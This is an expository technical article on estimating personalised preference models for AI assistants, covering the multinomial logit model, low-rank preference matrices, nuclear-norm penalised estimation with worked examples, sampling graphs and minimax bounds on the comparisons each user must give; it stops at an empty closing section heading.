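# Personalised preference models for assistants: how many comparisons each user must give, and whether users' preferences share a low-rank structure

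## Pairwise choices and the multinomial logit model

A personalised preference model predicts which response from an AI assistant a given person would choose. Developers already use preference models to train assistants, but these models are usually not personalised. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, and further training steers the assistant towards high-scoring responses.

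Most reward models learn one scale of quality from everybody's votes, without accounting for who cast which vote. This works where people agree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what happens where they disagree. Suppose a subjective question has two possible answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. An assistant that always gives the majority's answer lets down 49% of people every time, and one that mixes the answers in proportion to the votes lets down everybody about half the time. Averaging can also cancel out opposing preferences. If one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one, a shared reward model scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*,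 2026).

Fitting a separate model to each person avoids the averaging, but there is too little data per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) reports that the January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that many large datasets are also anonymous, so their votes can't be grouped by person.

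A middle course is to estimate all users' preferences together, assuming that they combine a small number of shared dimensions. Everyone's votes then help to find the dimensions, and each user's own votes are needed only to locate that user along them. How many votes each user must give depends on how users' preferences resemble one another, and making this precise requires a model of choice.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

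A utility is a number for how much a user likes an item or response. In the multinomial logit (MNL) model, the probability that a user chooses an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Writing Θij for the utility of item j to user i, the probability that user i chooses j from a menu S is

P(j from S) = exp(Θij) / (sum of exp(Θik) over all k in S).

With only two options, j and k, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry form:

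P(j over k) = exp(Θij) / (exp(Θij) + exp(Θik)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Θij − Θik))).

The last expression is the logistic function of the utility difference, abbreviated as σ(Θij − Θik). A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

The exponentials follow from a simple account of why people choose inconsistently. In what economists call a random utility model, a user has fixed utilities, perceives each of them with a fresh random error, and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017), which analyses the MNL model for many users at once, writes the perceived utility as Θij + ξij, where each error ξij is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. This distribution has a single peak and a longer tail on the right, and the chance that a draw falls below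 x is exp(−exp(−x)).

Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, works through the derivation. Let two options have utilities v1 and v2. The user picks option 1 when v1 + ξ1 exceeds v2 + ξ2, in other words when ξ2 is smaller than ξ1 + v1 − v2. If ξ1 happens to equal x, the chance of that is exp(−exp(−(x + v1 − v2))). Averaging over all values of x, with the Gumbel density exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)) as the weight, gives

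P(1 over 2) = ∫ exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)) · exp(−exp(−(x + v1 − v2))) dx.

The substitution t = exp(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−(v1 − v2)))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(v1 − v2))), the two-option formula. The formula extends to more options because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable. All the options other than option 1 can therefore be treated as a single option whose utility is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated utilities. Substituting this utility for v2 in the two-option formula gives the general formula.

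*Logit* (2009) recounts that Luce derived the formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, Marley later showed that Gumbel errors lead to it, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974. Luce's axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. McFadden's example shows how restrictive this is. A traveller chooses between a car and a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that differs only in its paint. If all three have equal utility, the model cuts the car's share from a half to a third, even though the choice between driving and taking a bus has not changed. The same problem would arise if a user chose among three or more drafts from an assistant and some were nearly identical.

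### Why only differences count

Adding 10 to all of a user's utilities multiplies each exponential in the formula by exp(10), which cancels. The absolute level of anyone's utilities therefore can't be estimated from choices, however many are collected. But doubling a user's utilities doubles the differences between them and makes the choices more predictable, so the spread of the random error sets the unit of measurement.

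Many sets of utilities describe the same behaviour, so an analyst has to pick one. Analysts usually centre each user's utilities, subtracting their mean so that they sum to zero. When items fall into groups, such as cars and phones, and nobody compares items from different groups, Negahban and colleagues centre within each group, because each group then has its own arbitrary level.

Responses to different prompts are groups of this kind, and *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a model does not account for this. A reward model might give the preferred and rejected responses scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the preferred response to the second, and that gap is meaningless. Centring the scores within each prompt turns both pairs into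 0.5 and −0.5.

### A preference matrix for four users

Suppose five responses to one request differ in length and warmth, and each has a score from −1 to 1 on both, written as (length, warmth). Response A is long and warm (1, 1), B is long and cool (1, −1), C is short and warm (−1, 1), D is short and cool (−1, −1), and E is medium on both (0, 0). Four imaginary users put different weights on the two dimensions. A user's utility for a response is their weight on length times its length score, plus their weight on warmth times its warmth score.

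| User | Weights (length, warmth) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Ben | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Carla | (1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Dev | (−1, 1.5) | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The five columns of utilities form the preference matrix Θ, with one row for each of the d1 users and one column for each of the d2 items. Every row sums to zero, so the matrix is already centred.

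When Ana chooses between B and C, her utilities differ by 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, so she picks the long, cool response with probability σ(1), about 0.73. For Ben the difference is −1.5 − 1.5 = −3, so he picks it with probability σ(−3), about 0.05.

Now suppose that only votes are available, and that nobody knows the weights or even that length and warmth matter. Enough votes from Ana, Ben and Carla would show that each user's utility difference between A and C equals their utility difference between B and D. Dev has compared only A with C, and his votes suggest a utility difference of about 2 in favour of C. If he fits the pattern, he will pick D over B with probability σ(2), about 0.88, although he has never compared the two. The other users' votes show how his choices are related, but they could not have shown that he likes short replies.

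*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) writes each user's weights as a population term shared by all users plus an individual deviation. In the example, the four users' weights average to (0, 1), so the population term is a preference for warmth, and Ana's deviation is (1, −0.5). A model that kept only the population term would predict a 50% chance of choosing A over C, but two users have an 88% chance of choosing the long response and the other two have an 88% chance of choosing the short one.

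Pooling votes also does not reliably recover average utility. If 70% of users have Ana's utilities and 30% have Ben's, response B beats C in about 53% of votes (0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.53), even though B's average utility is 0.2 lower. Ben's group feels more strongly, but one vote per person cannot record how strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled votes ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. This result assumes unlimited votes and a fully flexible reward function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cautions that the rule pooling follows is harder to identify with the sparse votes and restricted models used in practice.

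### What rank measures

The rank of a preference matrix is the smallest number r of shared dimensions needed to build every row. In the example it is two, since Carla's row equals Ben's plus twice Ana's, and Dev's equals Ana's plus twice Ben's. Rank here refers to the centred matrix, because adding an arbitrary constant to each user's row can raise the rank by one without affecting any choice.

A matrix has low-rank structure when its rank r is much smaller than both the number of users and the number of items. Ten thousand users and a thousand responses make ten million utilities, but a rank-five matrix of that size has only about 55,000 free parameters, or between five and six per user. Negahban and colleagues observe that without such a restriction, users' rows are unrelated and each user's preferences must be learned separately. They assume that a handful of factors such as quality, price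 and aesthetics govern people's choices, and they estimate these factors from the data by penalising the nuclear norm, a computable substitute for rank. Real preferences need only be approximately low-rank, but anything the shared dimensions don't capture remains as error.

Quite different populations can produce a low rank. In the simplest case, all users are alike, so every row of the matrix is the same, the matrix has rank one, and a single ranking describes everybody, as a Bradley–Terry model of pooled votes assumes. The rank is also one if half the users have exactly the opposite tastes of the other half, because their rows are the same row multiplied by −1. Eldagla and colleagues let user weights take either sign so that one dimension can represent both a user who likes something and a user who dislikes it.

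A population may also consist of a few discrete types. If there are r types and users of the same type have the same utilities, the matrix has at most r distinct rows, so its rank is at most r. Learning about a new user then means identifying the user's type.

In the third case tastes vary continuously, as in the table. A million users could each weight length and warmth differently, and the rank would still be two. Economists have long used models of this form. Heckman presents a version in which each person's weights on the characteristics of a good equal a population average plus a random personal departure from it. Eldagla and colleagues apply the same split to reward models with a shared basis, which is a small set of reward functions common to all users.

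### Three questions to keep apart

A low-rank model can fit people's choices well even when they all have the same preferences, because complete agreement is low rank. A good fit therefore does not show that people differ, let alone that an assistant would gain by treating them differently. The case for personalised models depends on the answers to three separate questions.

Conflicting votes are weak evidence that users differ in lasting ways. If two people have identical utilities, and both value one response one unit above the other, random error alone will make them disagree about that pair 39% of the time. One person asked twice will contradict their earlier answer equally often. A lasting difference has to show up again when the same people make further choices.

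Differences between users' preferences might be large and stable but have no common pattern, so that other users' votes don't help predict what is peculiar to each user. The relevant rank is that of users' deviations from the population direction, because a strong shared taste can make the whole preference matrix look low-rank even when the differences between users span many dimensions.

Even if users' preferences differ in ways that have a simple structure, the differences may be too small to learn from the available votes. Barreto and colleagues show that when all users agree, a model able to tell them apart is no more accurate than one that isn't, and may need more training examples to reach the same error.

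Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 people two years after they had rated chatbot responses for PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. A model fine-tuned on each person's own ratings did only marginally better with these people than one fine-tuned on everybody's. The small margin could mean that their tastes were similar, that their tastes had changed over the two years, or that there were too few ratings to learn from. Eldagla and colleagues narrowed the possibilities using the original PRISM data. They found no reliable gain from modelling individual deviations, but their method did recover artificial differences between users that they added to the same data. They do not conclude that individual preferences are absent, because the method could have missed weaker or differently encoded ones.

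### Sample complexity and minimax rates

Whether the data suffice depends partly on the sample complexity, which is the number of observations needed to reach a given error. In preference data, each observation is a comparison. If d1 users make n comparisons in total, the average per user is m = n/d1, which is about 2.7 for the Chatbot Arena dataset.

The minimax rate describes the best that any method can guarantee. For a fixed number of comparisons and a class of possible preference matrices, such as those of rank r with utilities below some limit, each estimator's worst case is the matrix on which its expected error is largest. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve, and the minimax rate is how fast that error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Theorists usually establish this rate by proving an upper bound that a specific estimator achieves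 and a lower bound that no estimator can beat.

Aiyer and Shao ask how many times a user must repeat the same comparison before one can rank models by average utility across a population, assuming nothing about how users resemble each other. If the smallest gap between two models' average utilities is Δ, the number of repetitions a straightforward method needs grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². Better methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

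For low-rank preference matrices, Negahban and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that agree up to a logarithmic factor. Reducing the number of pairwise comparisons much further would therefore require stronger assumptions about users, because no estimator can do so under the same assumptions.

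## Estimating many users' preferences together

Negahban and colleagues achieve their upper bound with an estimator that fits all users' utilities at once. It searches for a preference matrix that makes the observed votes probable while using few shared dimensions.

### A likelihood with a penalty

Suppose that in vote i, user u chooses between items j and k. Let δi = Θuj − Θuk be the difference between the two utilities, and let yi be 1 if the user picks j and 0 if the user picks k. Averaged over n votes, the log-likelihood is

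ℓ(Θ) = (1/n) · (sum of yi·δi − log(1 + exp(δi)) over all votes i).

The likelihood is highest for the matrix that gives the users' actual choices the highest probability. Maximising it without restrictions works badly, because each user's row is then estimated separately and having few votes per user pushes the estimates to extremes. If Dev has voted once, for C over A, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated difference between C and A grows, so it never reaches a maximum.

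Subtracting a penalty proportional to the rank of the matrix is an obvious remedy, but it does not help an algorithm that improves the matrix in small steps. Rank is a whole number, so weakening a shared dimension does not lower the rank until that dimension disappears. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, note that fitting a matrix under a limit on its rank is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time.

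Negahban and colleagues penalise the nuclear norm instead. A singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of patterns, each combining one set of user weights with one set of item scores, and the singular value measures the pattern's strength. The table for Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev contains two patterns, warmth (singular value 4.47) and length (singular value 4). The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, here 2, and the nuclear norm is their sum, here 8.47. The nuclear norm falls gradually as a pattern weakens. Both it and the negative log-likelihood are convex functions of the matrix, so an algorithm that keeps reducing their weighted sum can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The penalty still removes weak patterns completely, much as a penalty on the absolute size of regression coefficients sets some of them to exactly zero.

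The estimate is the matrix that minimises

−ℓ(Θ) + λ · (nuclear norm of Θ),

subject to two conditions: each row sums to zero, and no utility is larger than α in absolute value. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the theory it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the penalty matters less as votes accumulate.

Requiring each user's utilities to sum to zero fixes their arbitrary level. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Lu and Negahban, 2014) gives two reasons for the limit α. First, if a matrix is all zeros except that one user has a utility of 1 for one item and −1 for another, randomly chosen comparisons would almost certainly miss the few that reveal this, so a theory of sparse data has to exclude matrices with such isolated spikes. Second, very large utilities are hard to tell apart. A difference of 5 gives a choice probability of 99.3% and a difference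 of 10 gives 99.995%, and distinguishing them would take hundreds of votes on the same pair. In practice nobody knows α, and Negahban and colleagues did not enforce the limit in their experiments.

### One iteration with two users

The algorithm, proximal gradient descent, starts with all utilities at zero. At each step, it adjusts the utility matrix slightly to fit the votes better, then shrinks the matrix's singular values.

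Among the first four responses, Ana has picked A over C and B over D. Dev has picked C over A and has never compared B with D.

At the start, every choice has a predicted probability of 50%, so each of the three votes leaves a prediction error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gradient divides this by the number of votes, which gives 1/6. With a step size of 6, each vote therefore adds 1 to the utility of the chosen response and subtracts 1 from that of the rejected response:

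| User | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dev | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Up to this point Dev's row reflects only his own vote, and he appears indifferent between B and D.

The singular value decomposition of this table gives two patterns, with singular values of 2.29 and 0.87. In the stronger pattern, Ana has a weight of 0.85 and Dev a weight of −0.53, and the four responses score 0.60, 0.37, −0.60 and −0.37. The weights have opposite signs because Ana and Dev have opposite tastes along this pattern. Adding the weaker pattern restores the original numbers, including Dev's two zeros.

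Shrinkage subtracts the step size times λ from each singular value and replaces negative results with zero. If λ is 1/6, it subtracts 1, leaving 1.29 and 0. Only the stronger pattern survives, and multiplying it out gives the new estimate:

| User | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.66 | 0.41 | −0.66 | −0.41 |
| Dev | −0.41 | −0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Dev's utility for D is now 0.50 higher than for B, so the model predicts that he will pick D with 62% probability. This prediction comes entirely from Ana's votes. Because Dev disagreed with her once, the estimate treats him as her opposite. That guess is unreliable with two users, but with thousands of users each pattern is based on many people's votes.

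The strength of the penalty, λ, controls how much of this borrowing occurs. Halving λ keeps both patterns and reduces Dev's predicted difference between D and B to 0.32. A λ above 0.38 removes both patterns and makes every prediction 50%. Shrinkage can also remove a real taste shared by only a few users, because its singular value is small.

In the next iteration, Ana's choice of A over C has a predicted probability of 79%, so the error on that vote is 0.21 and the correction is smaller. Negahban and colleagues adjust the step size using the two most recent estimates, and stop when a bound on the remaining error falls below 0.00001. The rows keep summing to zero without further adjustment because each vote adds and subtracts the same amount.

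### The sampling graph

The accuracy of the estimate depends on which pairs users compare as well as on how many votes they give. Negahban and colleagues represent the selection of pairs with a sampling graph, which has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that a user might compare. Each edge has a weight Pjk, which is half the probability that a vote concerns items j and k.

The graph's Laplacian L is a matrix built from these weights. Its diagonal entry for an item is the total weight of that item's edges, and its entry for a pair of items is −Pjk. If e is a list of the errors in one user's estimated utilities, then

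eᵀLe = sum of Pjk · (ej − ek)² over all pairs of items.

This sum measures how much the errors affect the votes. Suppose an estimate for three items puts the first item's utility 1 too low and the third item's 1 too high. If users compare all three pairs equally often, each weight is 1/6 and the sum is (1 + 1 + 4)/6 = 1. If they compare only the first item with the second and the second with the third, equally often, each weight is 1/4 and the sum is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The votes then carry roughly half as much information about the same errors.

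For a mistake of a given size, the lowest possible visibility is set by the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of L, or spectral gap. Negahban and colleagues compare four designs:

- In a complete graph, users compare all pairs equally often. The spectral gap is 1/(d2 − 1), the largest possible.
- In a star graph, users compare every item with the same central item. The gap is about half as large.
- In a line graph, users compare each item only with its neighbours. With 300 items, the difference between the first and the last has to be pieced together from 299 estimated differences, and their errors accumulate.
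- In a barbell graph, users compare all pairs within each half of the items, but only one pair links the halves. With 300 items and equally likely pairs, one vote in 22,351 compares an item from one half with an item from the other.

The spectral gaps of line and barbell graphs shrink much faster than those of the other two as the number of items grows.

Negahban and colleagues tested the four designs on simulated data from 300 users and 300 items, with preferences of rank 4 and a largest utility of 5. When they drew the preferences at random, all four designs gave about the same error. The average utilities of any two large sets of items were similar, so it hardly mattered that few votes linked them. They then gave the two halves of the items different average utilities or, in another version, made the average change steadily along the line. The line and barbell designs then produced much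 larger errors in the utilities. The error weighted by the sampling graph stayed about the same, because it counts only differences between items that users compare.

A developer who compares every response with one reference response therefore loses little accuracy. Comparing each version of an assistant only with the previous one is riskier, because quality is likely to drift across versions.

The full estimator also uses the Laplacian in its penalty, which is the nuclear norm of ΘL^(1/2) rather than of Θ. When all pairs are equally likely, this has the same effect as the plain penalty in the worked example. If the probabilities are unknown, the observed frequency of each pair can replace them, which made almost no difference to the error in the simulations.

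### Learning across groups of items

When nobody compares cars with phones, the sampling graph splits into separate pieces, but a user's taste in cars can still help predict that user's taste in phones. In the worked example, no vote compared A or C with B or D. Dev voted only on A and C, but Ana's votes on both pairs made it possible to predict Dev's preference between B and D.

If an analyst splits n votes among G equal groups of items and fits each group separately, each fit must estimate every user's preferences from only n/G votes. The theory of Negahban and colleagues implies that the error then grows in proportion to √G, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the error of a joint fit does not grow. They tested this with 360 simulated users, 360 items, rank 4 and 16,384 votes (about 46 per user). As the number of groups increased, the error of the joint fit stayed roughly constant and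 the error of the separate fits rose, though more slowly than √G.

The simulation assumed that the same four dimensions govern tastes in every group. If tastes in phones were unrelated to tastes in cars, each group would add its own dimensions and a joint fit would gain little. Similarly, what an assistant can learn across prompts depends on whether, for example, people who want short answers about cooking also want short answers about tax.

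### Food, jokes and an election

Negahban and colleagues also tested the estimator on real data, fitting it to part of each dataset and measuring how well it predicted the rest. They compared it with the same estimator without the penalty and with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings and here assumes that all users share a single ranking.

The first dataset, Food100, contains 250,320 judgements about 100 dishes. Each judgement records whether one dish is more similar to a second dish or to a third. The penalised estimator predicted held-out judgements clearly better than both alternatives, especially when training data were scarce, and its accuracy hardly fell as the training set shrank. The unpenalised model fitted the training data best but did worse on new judgements, a sign of overfitting. In a plot of the dishes' estimated positions, desserts, meat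 dishes and salads formed three separate clusters.

This experiment is good evidence that similarities between dishes have a low-rank structure. It isn't evidence about users, because the rows of the matrix are dishes and the model pools all participants' judgements.

The Jester dataset does contain individual tastes. Its users rated jokes on a continuous scale from −10 to 10, and Negahban and colleagues selected the 7,200 who had rated all 100. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, fitted a version of the estimator for rankings to a random subset of each person's jokes, and predicted the order of the rest. For most amounts of training data, the penalised estimator predicted better than both the shared ranking and the unpenalised model. With very little training data, the shared ranking did best because it has so few parameters that it is less prone to overfitting.

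Jester therefore shows that modelling individual tastes can improve predictions, but only after each person has supplied enough data. The conditions were unusually favourable, because people who rate 100 jokes are a dedicated minority of the dataset's 24,982 users, and ranking even ten jokes gives 45 pairwise comparisons. Most visitors to Chatbot Arena cast far fewer than 45 votes, which puts them closer to the conditions under which the shared ranking predicted better.

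The third dataset is an opinion poll from the 1997 Irish presidential election. Of 1,083 respondents, 807 ranked all five candidates. Negahban and colleagues sorted these 807 into 60 groups by sex, marital status, social class and location, and gave each group one row of the matrix, so each row represents about 13 people on average. The penalised estimator and the shared ranking tied, and both did much better than the unpenalised model.

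The estimated matrix showed two main voting blocs, one favouring Mary McAleese and the other Adi Roche. It also separated married voters from divorced and widowed ones, while social class made less difference. These patterns may be real, but allowing for them did not improve predictions. The poll is also a weak test of low-rank structure, because with five candidates and rows that sum to zero, the rank cannot exceed 4. The matrix estimated from all the data had rank 4, as the penalty had weakened some patterns without removing any.

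### Related estimators

Lu and Negahban published the first theoretical analysis of this approach to individual rankings. Their estimator is a simpler version that assumes all pairs are equally likely and so needs no sampling graph. They tested it on simulated rank-4 matrices with between 100 and 250 users and as many items. Larger matrices needed more votes but, as their theory predicted, the error curves for the four sizes nearly coincided once the number of votes was divided by r·d·log d, where r is the rank and d is the number of users. *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu, 2018) extends the estimator to rankings of several items and to purchases of two products together.

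Park and colleagues limit the nuclear norm, whereas the others penalise it. Their theory also differs in bounding the error in predicting choices rather than the error in the utilities themselves. Predicting choices is easier, because a model that does not distinguish a 99.3% preference from a 99.995% one still predicts almost every choice correctly.

All these estimators need a lot of memory and computation on large datasets, because they store the whole preference matrix and decompose it at every iteration. Park and colleagues therefore developed a second method, AltSVM, which stores only r weights for each user and r scores for each item instead of the whole matrix, and calculates utilities from them as needed. AltSVM replaces the nuclear norm with half the sum of the squared weights and scores. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the smallest value this quantity can take among the weights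 and scores that produce that matrix.

AltSVM alternates between updating the user weights with the item scores held fixed and updating the item scores with the user weights held fixed. It can update all users' weights in parallel. On several standard recommendation datasets, it ran faster and ranked items more accurately than the methods Park and colleagues compared it with.

However, the problem is no longer convex, so a method of this kind could converge to a poor solution. Negahban and colleagues left analysing such methods as an open problem. *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data* (Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser, 2025) gave the first guarantee, proving that a form of gradient descent on the weights and scores approaches the true solution exponentially fast, even when each user compares only a few pairs.

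Two of the proof's assumptions limit how far it applies to real votes. The algorithm must start close to the true solution, and it must observe exact choice probabilities, as if each user had answered every question so often that chance played no part. In simulations with up to 2,000 users and 3,000 items, the algorithm also converged from poor starting points, which suggests that the first assumption may be unnecessary. These simulations also used exact probabilities, so they do not show how well the method works with a single noisy vote per question.

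### Accuracy for individual users

Most of the guarantees above limit the error averaged over the whole matrix. That average can be small even when the errors for a few users are large, which matters if the purpose is to serve each user well. Two recent methods control the largest error in any single entry.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025) apply the nuclear-norm penalty to choice probabilities instead of utilities. Their matrix has a row for each user and a column for each pair of items. They fit it to the votes by least squares, convert each estimated probability into a utility difference, and average these differences to recover the utilities. The change makes a proof possible, because the standard technique for bounding individual entries fails with the logistic likelihood.

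Their model is also more flexible. A user's utility can be any sufficiently smooth function of an item's features, so the model can describe someone who likes medium-length replies best. After correcting for the bias that the penalty introduces, the analyst can compute confidence intervals for individual preferences and so tell when a user has cast too few votes to show which of two responses they prefer. However, the number of columns grows with the square of the number of items, so 1,000 responses would need 499,500 columns. The confidence intervals for individuals also assume that the analyst knows how many dimensions matter.

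*Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) keeps the logistic likelihood and uses the nuclear-norm estimate only as a starting point. The method divides the votes into three parts. It uses the first to produce the initial estimate and its shared dimensions, the second to re-estimate each column's scores on those dimensions, and the third to re-estimate each row's weights. Each re-estimation is a logistic regression with only r unknowns. Together, the re-estimations turn a guarantee about average error into one about the error in every entry.

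In their application the rows are types of task and the columns are language models. Using LM Arena votes on ten task categories and thirty leading models, they identified the best models for each task much more reliably than separate Bradley–Terry fits did when each task had few votes. The same calculations would work with users as rows, but the last regression would then have to estimate r weights from one person's votes within a third of the data. A task category can collect thousands of votes, while a typical Arena visitor would contribute about one.

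## How many comparisons the bounds require

Negahban and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for low-rank preference matrices. These show how the number of comparisons per user depends on the numbers of users, items and shared dimensions, but the constants in the proofs are so large that the bounds give only a very loose estimate of the number itself.

### The upper bound

Suppose that users compare all pairs of items equally often. The root-mean-square error E is the typical gap between an estimated utility and the true one:

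E² = (sum of squared errors over all users and items) / (d1·(d2 − 1)).

If the preference matrix has rank r, then with probability at least 1 − 2/(d1 + d2)³,

E ≤ c · A · √( r · max(d1, d2 − 1) · log(d1 + d2) / n ).

Here n is the total number of comparisons, the logarithm is natural, and c is the same constant for every dataset. The factor A = α + 1/ψ(2α) depends only on α, the largest utility the model allows. The function ψ(x) = exp(x)/(1 + exp(x))² is the variance of a vote between two items whose utilities differ by x. It is 0.25 when the user is indifferent and 0.105 when the difference is 2, the largest possible if α is 1. When α is large, ψ(2α) is close to zero and A is very large, which reflects how hard it is to tell very large utilities apart.

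The full bound also contains a term that shrinks as 1/n, which Negahban and colleagues attribute to a weakness in their proof. With 1,000 users and 1,000 items, this term stops mattering after about 7,600 comparisons in total.

For other sampling graphs, the same bound applies to the error weighted by the graph. In every case, the typical mistake in a utility difference is √2 times this error, E, for a random user and one of the pairs that users compare. If E is 0.1, the typical mistake is 0.14, which turns a true 50% choice probability into a prediction of about 54%. If E is 1, the typical mistake is 1.4 and the prediction is about 80%.

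The analyst does not need to know r to use the estimator, because the penalty λ depends only on the sampling graph, the numbers of users and items, and n. If the matrix is only approximately low-rank, the bound gains a term for the part of the matrix that a rank-r approximation leaves out.

### Why few votes can be enough

Let Δ be the estimated matrix minus the true one. The estimate minimises the penalised loss over all permitted matrices, so its penalised loss cannot exceed that of the true matrix. The proof uses this to bound the size of Δ.

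At the true matrix, the slope of the loss is an average over votes, where each vote contributes the difference between its outcome (0 or 1) and its true probability. These differences have mean zero, so the slope is pure noise. When there are at least as many users as items, the largest singular value of this noise, suitably rescaled, is very unlikely to exceed √32 · √(log(d1 + d2)/n). Negahban and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to twice that level, 8√2 · √(log(d1 + d2)/n), so that the penalty is strong enough to suppress patterns that noise alone could create.

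A penalty of this strength also limits the nuclear norm of the error Δ to 4√(2r) times its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For r = 5 this factor is 12.6, whereas the ratio can reach 31.6 for an arbitrary 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. The error must therefore consist mostly of a few patterns that run across many users and items.

It remains to show that an error of this shape can be detected from the votes. With so few votes, the loss is flat in many directions, so an isolated error in one user's row can go undetected. An error spread across the whole matrix will be detected, because randomly chosen votes keep involving entries that it affects.

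Restricted strong convexity makes this idea precise. It applies to candidate error matrices whose entries are bounded and whose nuclear norm is small relative to their Frobenius norm. With high probability, the average squared effect of any such matrix on the utility differences in the observed votes is at least one-sixth of the average expected from random votes. The loss therefore curves upwards in every direction the error is likely to take, even though it is flat in others.

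Lu and Negahban proved a version of this for uniformly chosen pairs, and the later proof follows the same plan. It groups the candidate errors by size into shells, each about 5% larger than the one before. Within a shell, the chance that any candidate goes undetected is exponentially small, and the sum of these chances over all the shells is still very small. The argument works only if n is below a certain limit, which matters once the constants are filled in.

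Combining the noise level, the shape of the error and the curvature gives

ψ(2α) · E² / 6 ≤ (3/2) · λ · 4√(2r) · √d1 · E,

and dividing by E leaves E ≤ 36 · λ · √(2r·d1) / ψ(2α). The constant 36 is 6 × 3/2 × 4. Errors outside the restricted set need a separate argument, which adds the α in the factor A.

### The lower bound

For any estimator, there is a rank-r matrix with utilities no larger than α on which the expected error is at least

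c′ · exp(−α) · √( r · d1 / n ),

where c′ is another fixed constant. The bound holds once n is large enough.

The proof treats estimation as a guessing problem. Negahban and colleagues construct a packing, a large set of rank-r matrices that are all at least some distance s apart. They pick one at random and generate n votes from it. An analyst who could always estimate the matrix to within s/2 could also identify which one was picked, so if identifying it is impossible, so is estimating it that accurately.

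One can build such a collection by fixing r patterns of item scores and tossing a coin for each user and pattern to decide whether the user's weight on that pattern is positive or negative. Two random sequences of r·d1 tosses almost always disagree in about half the places, so very many of these matrices lie far apart. The proof uses about exp(r·d1/256) of them.

Fano's inequality compares the information the analyst needs with the information the votes provide. Identifying one matrix in the collection takes about r·d1/256 units of information, the logarithm of the number of candidates. If each matrix lies within s of zero, n votes provide at most 32·n·exp(2α)·s² units, because matrices that are close together produce similar votes. When the votes provide less than about half the information needed, the analyst picks the wrong matrix at least half the time. The largest s at which this happens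 is exp(−α)·√(r·d1/n)/128.

With very few votes, this formula would imply errors larger than the utilities, so the theorem includes a cap. For equally likely pairs, the printed cap is, again up to a constant, α times the larger of 1/√(d2 − 1) and d2/√(d1·log d), where d is the average of d1 and d2. This looks like a mistake, because the cap grows without limit as users and items increase together, even though estimating every utility as zero can never give an error much larger than α. The corresponding theorem for rankings has a cap of about α/√(log d) when users and items are equal in number. With that cap, the main formula would apply once each user has cast on the order of r·log d votes.

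### Where the bounds agree

If there are at least as many users as items, the upper bound on the error is proportional to √(r·d1·log(d1 + d2)/n) and the lower bound to √(r·d1/n). These bounds differ by a logarithmic factor and constants, so no other method can need substantially fewer comparisons as the problem grows.

If items outnumber users, the upper bound depends on d2, but the lower bound still depends on d1. With 100 users and 1,000 items, the two bounds differ by a factor of ten, in addition to the logarithmic factor. The lower bound is probably the loose one, because the coin-toss construction varies only the users' weights and treats the item scores as known, whereas an analyst has to estimate both. For rankings, Negahban and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows with the number of items when items outnumber users.

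The agreement also depends on treating α as fixed. The upper bound on the error grows roughly as exp(2α), while the lower bound shrinks as exp(−α). The gap in the number of comparisons therefore grows roughly as exp(6α), which is a factor of about 400 when α is 1 and 10 trillion when α is 5.

### From a total to comparisons per user

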